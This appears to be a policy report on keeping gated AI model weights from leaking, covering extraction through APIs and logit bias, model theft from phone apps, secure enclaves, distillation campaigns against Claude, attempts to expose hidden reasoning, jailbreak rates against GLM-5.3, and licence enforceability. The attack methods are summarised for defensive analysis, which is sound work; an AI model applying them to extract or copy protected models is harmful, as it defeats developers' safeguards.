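A model's overall size is harder to hide than its weights. Developers often keep the size secret because it helps competitors estimate what the model costs to run. Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method that estimates size using only the probability of each token produced and the time the model takes to respond. They tested it on 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights. Its estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. When NightVision was given the true hidden dimension, its estimates of the number of layers and total size were off by roughly 50% for models with at least 3 billion weights.

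NightVision took about 400 billion tokens for a typical target, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. That is 12 to 190 times what the 2024 method would need for the same accuracy. It also relies on prompts that look nothing like normal text, so a recipient of a gated model who tried it would stand out in the developer's logs. A provider that showed no probabilities would block the first half of the method, on which the timing half depends.

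*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size using only its answers to questions, so no restriction on probabilities would stop the method. Li asked models up to 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. A model cannot work out an obscure founding date by reasoning, so it has to store the date, and storing more facts takes more weights. After calibrating the test on 93 open models of known size, Li could estimate the size of a closed model to within a factor of about three. A model estimated at 1 trillion weights might have anywhere from 330 billion to 3 trillion. The test costs little to run and is hard to prevent, but it does not reveal the value of any particular weight.

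Logit bias remains a weakness in services that still offer it. Carlini and colleagues had shown that users could recover the differences between scores with this feature alone, by adjusting a token's bias until the model's choice changed. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that rounding errors also reveal the scores' absolute level, which ordinary probabilities conceal. Chen and Gong used this to recover the complete last layer of a small model, 512 by 64 weights, up to the usual linear transformation. Their simple remedy is to subtract the highest score from all the others before applying the bias.

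### Models locked inside phone apps

Apps that recognise faces or scan documents often include the model so the app can work quickly and offline. The weights are then on the user's phone, whether or not the developer meant them to be readable.

The best-known measurement is by Sun and colleagues in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021). According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), they found that 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all, and they could still extract models from 66% of those that did. Models could therefore be obtained from about 80% of the apps.

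Newer figures are also discouraging. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites a survey of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models. Those two numbers do not give a success rate, because most apps contain no model. The review reports that 49% of all models could be extracted from app packages, or 34% if identical models count once. It also describes DeMistify, an automated tool that succeeded in reusing the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The tool could bypass licence checks, and the review concludes that current encryption and code scrambling are insufficient against it.

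These percentages come from different samples and measure different things, so they do not show whether protection has improved since 2021. They also describe mass-market apps, whose makers may have had little reason to spend much on protecting a small model. A developer delivering a valuable model to 20 vetted customers would presumably try harder. It would also need a far lower failure rate, because one extracted copy can spread as widely as one a recipient posts deliberately.

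Extracting one copy of a model can also make the copies that remain locked easier to attack. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) points out that an attacker can study an exposed model to find inputs that fool it, then use them against the same model on other people's devices.

### Encryption and secure hardware

Encryption protects a stored model from a thief who steals a disk or intercepts a download but lacks the key. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights of an ordinary encrypted model before running it, so the recipient's machine must have the key and hold the readable weights in memory, where someone who controls the machine can look for them. This is why so many of the encrypted app models were still extractable.

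Secure hardware is designed to take that control away from the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a processor that other software, including the operating system, cannot read. In a step called remote attestation, the chip produces a signed statement of which software is running inside the enclave. If it is the version the developer approved, the developer releases the key, and the weights become readable only inside the enclave. An administrator who copies the machine's disk or ordinary memory gets only encrypted data.

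*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists this kind of hardware among the defences against model extraction, along with watermarks, licensing and legal liability, and argues that none is enough alone. Requiring the hardware would exclude some recipients, because older machines often lack the necessary chips. It also shifts the developer's trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever wrote the software inside the enclave, where one bug could expose the weights.

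A secure enclave is most useful against people at the recipient who have some access but not complete control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting how many people can reach a model's weights on their own authority and having staff work through controlled interfaces. The recommendation is meant for the developer's own staff, but an enclave can apply the same rule in a customer's building. A bank's analysts could use the model without any of them, or any single administrator, being able to copy it.

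The machine's owner is much harder to defend against than a hacker working over the internet, who has to get in, avoid notice and move a very large file out. An owner can disconnect the machine, open it, and spend months measuring its electrical signals or interfering with its power supply, with nobody watching. If an attempt destroys the machine, the owner may be able to buy another. The owner needs to succeed only once, because fixing the chip's protections afterward won't recover the weights. Shevlane describes controlling local copies as an uphill struggle, and that applies here too, although good hardware makes the weights much harder to extract.

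A developer that delivers a model locally also loses the query limits and logs that come with hosting. A customer with a disconnected server can ask the model anything, as often as the hardware allows. This makes parameter extraction and distillation easier, even if the customer can't break the lock. The developer should restrict the numerical detail in the model's answers as strictly as it would for a hosted model.

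### How extraction compares with the other routes

A recipient who uses a frontier model through a typical restricted interface can today learn roughly how large the model is and perhaps its approximate hidden dimension. If the provider exposes enough detail about scores, the recipient may also recover the last layer, which is about 1% or 2% of the weights. No published method recovers enough of a commercial language model to run it.

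Sharing a downloaded file gives the recipient every weight for the price of a portable drive, and lending a login gives an outsider free use of the working model. Breaking a locked copy could also yield every weight, at a one-time cost to the owner that depends on the lock and is hard to estimate. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction was a greater threat than distillation, which uses a model's ordinary answers to produce a working substitute. For hosted models, the threat from distillation has since grown relative to extraction, because providers can remove probabilities and logit bias from an interface but not the answers.

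## Building a substitute from answers or published descriptions

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and a developer trains a second model (the student) to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also distill someone else's model without permission.

### How distillation works

The student model in distillation is usually a base model already trained on a huge amount of text. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which tested how closely a student could imitate ChatGPT.

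The first step is to choose prompts. To copy one narrow skill, answering factual questions, the team took ten sample questions with answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. Copying ChatGPT in general required far more varied prompts.

Collecting the answers doesn't always require an account. The team gathered data for the general experiment without querying OpenAI, using about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website, 27,000 answers from an existing dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

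The distiller then throws out poor material. Gudibande and colleagues removed duplicates and non-English conversations. Software can check whether answers in mathematics or programming are right, and a strong model can grade answers that software cannot check.

Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer to a prompt more probable. In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student was instead trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that commercial interfaces don't reveal enough for this. A recipient who has downloaded the teacher's weights can compute all the probabilities.

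Finally, the distiller tests the student on new questions and collects more answers where it does badly.

### What the students of 2023 learned

Distillation looked cheap at first. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. Gudibande and colleagues initially got similar results. Raters who didn't know which model had written each answer judged about 70% of the distilled model's answers to be equal to ChatGPT's or better.

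Tests of knowledge gave a very different picture. This table shows the percentage of factual questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

General imitation of ChatGPT made the student models worse at factual questions but taught them its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The students also adopted ChatGPT's confident tone, so a rater who didn't know the subject could easily miss their mistakes. Narrow imitation closed more than half of the larger student's gap with ChatGPT.

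Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, roughly a thousandth of what a base model learns from. They argue that such training mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT answers. Someone with a weak base model therefore had little to gain from distillation in 2023, but downloadable base models have become much better since.

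### Reasoning traces and agent tasks

Distillers have also had better training material since late 2024, when leading models began writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are more useful for training a student model than the answers alone because they show how the teacher model reached each answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by using its own reasoning model, R1, to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The scores below come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Weights are in billions, and R1's figure counts only the weights it uses for any one token.

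| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-weight student scored within four points of its teacher on MATH but 12 points below it on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The smallest student scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, which a rival developer would have had to obtain if R1 had been closed.

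Epoch AI cautiously concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Savings on a single benchmark can be much larger. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result.

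The ability to do agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, is harder to copy from transcripts alone. The student model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, and another model's attempts cannot replace these. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert describes distillation as the start of a long process. A developer typically trains on around a million prompts with good answers, then does much more filtering and reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

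Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead. This is a problem for gating, since developers often gate a model because it can do something others can't.

A student model can also outperform its teacher. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test in which models tried to break into ten simulated systems. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus. The test was small and the distillation is only alleged, but the method does not limit a student to its teacher's level if the student keeps learning on its own.

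### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, mainly to copy its coding, tool use and reasoning. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

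Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

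Anthropic made the next, larger accusation in a 10 June letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about operators it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic alleged that the operators had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

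By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories, including the three from February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these figures:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
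| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | – | no figure given |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two should not be added together. Some laboratories had also found ways to collect answers without writing prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through it.

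Other US developers have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers from US models automatically and used disguised routes to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google's threat intelligence group published a report on distillation on 12 February, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the same committee.

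The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly by publication, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. The attributions rest largely on Anthropic's private logs. Anthropic has an interest in making the campaigns look important, because it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated books (Fortune, 2026). Still, OpenAI's account of DeepSeek makes it harder to dismiss the whole pattern as Anthropic's invention.

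### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

Evidence that a laboratory collected Claude's answers does not prove that those answers made its models good. In a report on a joint investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. People who build models tend to think distillation contributed less.

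After Anthropic's February report, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage. Lambert still did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' results, partly because training on a given teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

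The September figures weaken the argument that the laboratories collected too few answers to matter. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of this was probably unusable or repetitive, and some of the traffic served other purposes, such as helping Alibaba's engineers write software. Even so, a shortage of answers can no longer have been holding these laboratories back.

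The other objections still apply. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it greatly. In August, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounted for more of a model's performance. Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude, which suggests that they were trained on its answers, but we can't tell from this how much the training improved them.

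Distillation probably saved these laboratories months of work in some areas, particularly coding and tool use, but it is probably not the reason they can build strong models. A better estimate would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers.

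The copies also lack some of the original's protections. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does, whereas Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Both can be true because a student that imitates ordinary conversations will learn some refusals, but a distiller can filter them out of the training data. The separate systems that detect misuse also remain on the original developer's servers.

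### Countermeasures

Identity checks are the simplest defence. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the account holder to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes each fake account more expensive, though people can get around it by using real customers' stolen keys. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

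Developers detect distillation by looking at traffic from many accounts together, because a distiller's individual prompts may look harmless. A request for careful data analysis is ordinary unless hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts so that it can act against all of them at once, and it shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies.

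Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the real reasoning, which suggests that showing only a summary should work well if the full trace stays hidden. But one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests with different techniques for exposing Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to expose the reasoning.

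The best evidence that any defence works comes from Zhipu. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results. But its staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

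The countermeasures have not stopped distillation. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose steeply between February and September, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation completely while selling access through an API.

### Vetted recipients and anonymous buyers

The laboratories in these campaigns were not approved recipients. They mostly hid who they were, and Anthropic would have refused them if they had applied openly. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about how often a vetted hospital or bank would distil a model it had agreed not to copy.

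The campaigns suggest that gating helps. All those in the September report targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic had seen no attempts against the gated Mythos models. It could have missed some, since the Discord group used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the public found out. But that group was a few people building websites, which is much harder to notice than a campaign that sends millions of prompts.

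Distillers need many accounts to collect answers quickly. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, one account would need more than three years to collect the million answers that Lambert considers typical. A gated model has few accounts, each belonging to someone the developer knows, so a recipient who wanted a million answers in a month would have to send over 30,000 requests a day. That volume would stand out unless the recipient had a legitimate reason for heavy use, such as scanning millions of lines of code for flaws.

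A recipient copying one narrow skill would be harder to catch. Gudibande and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to copy one, which an account could collect in a week at Alibaba's rate. A developer that gates a model because of one dangerous skill therefore cannot rely on volume alone to detect copying of that skill.

Developers also have to vet recipients well. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Outsiders can also steal an approved recipient's access key, or buy transcripts from a company whose software the recipient uses to reach the model. A developer could reduce these risks by approving the software as well as the recipient, and by asking recipients not to publish large collections of answers.

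### Rebuilding without access

Outsiders have sometimes rebuilt a model within months of its announcement. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version. OpenAI had described the model's design and how the training data was collected from the web. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, gathered similar data, trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it that August. OpenAI released its own in November. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a version but decided against it after talking to OpenAI. Persuasion stopped one of the two known efforts, which was not enough to keep such a model private.

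Restricting access to AlphaFold 3's weights also did not stop others from building similar models. Google DeepMind described its method in a scientific paper in May 2024, and researchers could download much of the necessary data from a public database of protein structures. The startup Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September. In November, within days of Google DeepMind making AlphaFold 3's weights available to academics, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1. Its licence allowed commercial use, so companies that could not get those weights could use Boltz-1 instead.

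Competitors can build a substitute from much less than a full description. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, when little information about it was public. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several laboratories followed with their own reasoning models within months.

But cost can slow rebuilding. GPT-3, which was over 100 times the size of GPT-2, appeared in May 2020, and Meta's close counterpart, OPT-175B, followed two years later. The quick re-creations are also easier to find than failed projects, so they make rebuilding look faster than it usually is.

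### How much time a gate buys

Restricting access to a model loses its value once a similar model is available to everyone, even if the restricted one never leaks. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest measured case. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was similarly good at building working attacks. In the Anthropic team's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

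Five months is in line with broader comparisons between open-weight and closed models. They differ in the skills they measure:

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
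| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models and the frontier for most of 2025, so the lead may be shrinking. The October estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about February or March, a little below Mythos Preview, so the defenders' lead may have been somewhat longer than five months.

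These figures reflect everything that separates open from closed models, such as computing power and research skill, so they don't measure how far gating itself slows a competitor. Zhipu reached roughly this level without known access to Mythos, although it had distilled other US models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that gating future models would only temporarily set back laboratories that rely on distillation, and would hurt small independent ones more than large technology companies.

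The gap is a better guide to how long a gate can keep a capability from criminals. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, criminals could have tried to use it from the first day. Instead, they had to wait for another developer to offer something similar with weaker controls, and the length of that wait depends on the least cautious developer able to build such a model. AISI saw one of its largest jumps in cyber ability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, so the head start could have been weeks if OpenAI had offered those abilities without safeguards.

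A leak does the most damage while the model is still far ahead of those anyone can download. Stable Diffusion's leak shortened Stability AI's restricted release by only a few days. If a recipient had obtained and posted Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026, defenders would have lost nearly all of their five-month lead. The same leak in September would have added much less to what attackers could already download.

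## What gating contracts forbid and whether courts would enforce them

Recipients of a gated model promise by contract to use it only for certain purposes and, usually, to keep it from outsiders. Developers' standard agreements are loose about the second promise, and US courts disagree about when a promise not to copy something is enforceable.

### The clauses

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which the software company Wind River reproduces in its list of licences, took effect when a recipient clicked "I Accept" or used the model. Meta granted a personal, non-transferable licence for non-commercial research.

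The agreement doesn't plainly ban giving the files to another person. It lets recipients "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and requires them to attach the licence to any copies they distribute. Its explicit bans on distribution are narrower, covering purposes such as commercial, military or surveillance use, distribution that breaks the law, and transfers to people or countries barred by export controls. Meta could argue that a personal licence doesn't include the right to post the weights on 4chan, and a court might well agree. But a recipient who had sent them to an unapproved colleague for research would have had a respectable defence. The agreement's definition of the licensed material also lists only programs, algorithms, code and software, not weights.

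Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 forbid recipients to publish the weights or share them outside their own organisation. People may use only weights they "received directly from Google", and recipients may not use the model's predictions to train a similar model.

Google DeepMind chose looser sharing rules for a newer model, AlphaGenome, which predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow a recipient to pass the weights to any other non-commercial organisation along with a copy of the terms, so Google does not approve everyone who receives the weights. The table compares these terms with LLaMA's.

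| | LLaMA (2023) | AlphaGenome (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the weights | No plain ban, but the licence is personal | Allowed to non-commercial organisations |
| Purpose | Non-commercial research | Non-commercial use and journalism, but no clinical use |
| Reverse engineering | No general ban, but recipients must not bypass security measures | Forbidden unless the law or the terms allow it |
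| Training other models | Forbidden for commercial purposes | Forbidden unless the terms allow it. The same restrictions apply to distilled copies |
| Security duties | None | None |
| Audit | None | None |
| Deletion | No duty | Immediate, if Google ends the recipient's right to use the model |
| Money | Recipient covers Meta's costs from claims that its breach causes | Recipient covers Google's costs from outsiders' lawsuits that its breach causes |
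| Law and courts | California, San Mateo County | California, Santa Clara County, with exceptions |

Neither agreement tells recipients how to store the weights. A laboratory that kept LLaMA on a poorly protected server would probably not have breached its agreement until somebody took the weights, and perhaps not even then. Meta and Google also have no right to inspect a recipient's computers, and neither agreement specifies what the recipient must pay for a leak.

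Developers of hosted models worry more about competitors. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collected these developers' terms from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic banned using its service to build or train competitors. Google's terms for its Gemini interface also prohibited attempts to "extract or replicate" the model, including its weights, which would cover both parameter extraction and distillation. In 2025, Anthropic's terms for business customers also barred them from reselling access without approval or helping anyone else break these rules.

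### Clicking and signing

When someone accepts a contract by clicking a button, it may be unclear whether the promise is theirs or their employer's. Meta required anyone accepting on an employer's behalf to confirm that they had full legal authority. Google asks AlphaGenome users to confirm that their organisation has authorised them "explicitly or implicitly". But universities usually let only certain officials sign contracts. If a doctoral student clicks "accept", the university can argue that it never agreed. If that succeeds, the developer is left with a claim against the student, who usually couldn't pay the damages a court might award for a serious leak.

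US courts generally enforce click-through agreements if the user had clear notice of the terms and clearly signalled acceptance. They are more sceptical when a website only links to its terms and treats every visitor as having agreed.

A developer can instead negotiate an agreement that an authorised official signs for the whole institution. The institution can promise to take responsibility for its staff and contractors, keep the weights on a particular system, and report a suspected leak within a day. It can also agree to let an auditor check these commitments and, when the project ends, to confirm in writing that it has deleted the files. An agreement that covered only the institution's employees, and not its contractors, would leave a gap like the one the Mythos outsiders used.

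Monash requires each AlphaFold 3 user to get a personal copy, but Michigan State University also offers access to an institutional copy. Users apply to the university's computing centre and acknowledge the terms. This arrangement means fewer copies and gives the university a record of who can use the model, but Google then relies on the university to decide who gets access.

Signed agreements take longer because lawyers on both sides have to read them. Google could hardly answer AlphaFold 3 requests within days if it negotiated with every university. Some public institutions also cannot legally accept standard clauses. Google's AlphaGenome terms do not require organisations to cover Google's costs if the law exempts them from such duties, and do not impose California law on government bodies outside the US federal government.

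### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that most AI terms of use would hold up in court. They start from the idea that a licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy a work on certain conditions. If nobody owns the work, people don't need permission, and the conditions lose their legal basis.

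Some argue that developers probably don't own the models and outputs they license. US copyright protects original human expression, not procedures or methods of operation. A training algorithm sets a model's weights, which serve as the procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The outputs are also hard to protect because a machine wrote them. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Many developers also give customers any rights in the outputs, while forbidding them to use those outputs to compete.

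Meta's LLaMA licence granted permission to copy the model "under Meta’s copyright interests". If Meta has no copyright in the weights, nobody needed that permission, including people who found the weights online. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers might own their weights, and no US court appears to have decided the question.

A developer can still sue for breach of contract, because people can promise not to copy something that nobody owns. But Henderson and Lemley argue that many of the people a developer would want to sue never made a valid contract with it, and that copyright law may displace the claim against those who did. They add that courts may refuse to enforce bans on training competing models because the bans restrict competition. This last risk is real under California law, which both Meta and Google chose. A California statute voids contracts that restrain someone from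 a lawful business, although the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are valid if they are reasonable.

Henderson and Lemley would mostly welcome that outcome. They think these terms discourage good-faith research and give companies control over material they don't own. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, but they acknowledge that developers would have even fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse if the terms were unenforceable.

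### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The thousands of people who downloaded LLaMA by torrent had not agreed to Meta's licence, so Meta could not sue them for breaking it. At most, it could sue the recipient who leaked the files, if it could identify that person.

Henderson and Lemley point out that a competitor can also distill a model without ever dealing with its developer, by collecting answers that users have posted online. Gudibande and colleagues took part of their data from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. A company that trained a model only on such conversations would have made no promise to OpenAI.

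Developers sometimes try to bind people who get the weights from someone else. Anyone who distributes AlphaGenome's weights must include a notice that Google's terms apply, and the terms are written to bind anyone who uses the weights. A court might hold that somebody who read the notice and then used the weights had accepted the terms. But a leaker can delete the notice before posting the files, and people who download those copies would not see any terms to accept.

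A developer may also be able to sue an outsider who knowingly persuades a recipient to break the contract, under what US law calls tortious interference. This could apply to a competitor that pays a recipient's employee for the weights, but would not apply to someone who merely finds them online.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

US copyright law can defeat a contract claim even when both parties agreed to the contract. Contract law is mainly state law, and Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or blocks, state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name.

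To decide whether copyright law blocks a contract claim, courts first ask whether the material is of the general kind that copyright deals with. It can be of that kind even if copyright does not protect it, as with the facts in a book. Courts then ask whether the plaintiff is claiming a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as control over copying or distribution. Copyright law could therefore block a developer's contract claim even if the developer has no copyright in its weights.

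Courts disagree about whether such contracts are enforceable. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a telephone directory, although copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone.

The appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, did not own the copyright in them, but its terms forbade visitors from copying them commercially. It had good evidence that its transcriptions were appearing in Google's search results, because it had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in some of them that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The court still rejected the claim, because a promise not to copy the lyrics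 was equivalent to copyright in them.

A California ruling relied on a broader version of this idea. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the owner of the social network X sued a company that collected public posts and sold the data, contrary to X's terms. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts that its users owned and X only had a licence to use, which conflicted with the balance Congress had struck between owners and the public. Meta and Google both send disputes to courts located in the federal district where Alsup ruled, though other judges there do not have to follow his decision.

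A developer should have a stronger case than X did, because it makes the weights itself and keeps them private, while X was trying to control posts that other people had written and published. The public also loses no access when a court holds a recipient to a promise of secrecy. The ruling is a greater threat to bans on using answers that a customer has already published.

Whether a claim rests on a promise can also affect whether copyright law displaces it. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a New York decision that copyright law displaces unjust enrichment claims over AI training. The publisher Ziff Davis sought the benefit OpenAI had allegedly gained from its articles. Such a claim does not depend on an agreement, so it is easier to treat as a disguised copyright claim than a claim that a recipient broke a specific promise.

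### What a negotiated agreement changes

Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss terms that companies impose on users they haven't vetted. A developer that vets a few hundred recipients can write a contract that avoids several of their objections.

A signature from an authorised official largely settles whether there is a contract and with whom. The agreement can also require a laboratory to encrypt its disks, report break-ins and admit auditors. Copyright has no equivalent to these duties, so a court is less likely to find that it displaces them. A duty of confidence is similarly distinct from a ban on copying, and it also helps a developer protect the weights as a trade secret. A developer that wants enforceable terms should therefore focus on these duties, which the LLaMA and AlphaGenome terms leave out.

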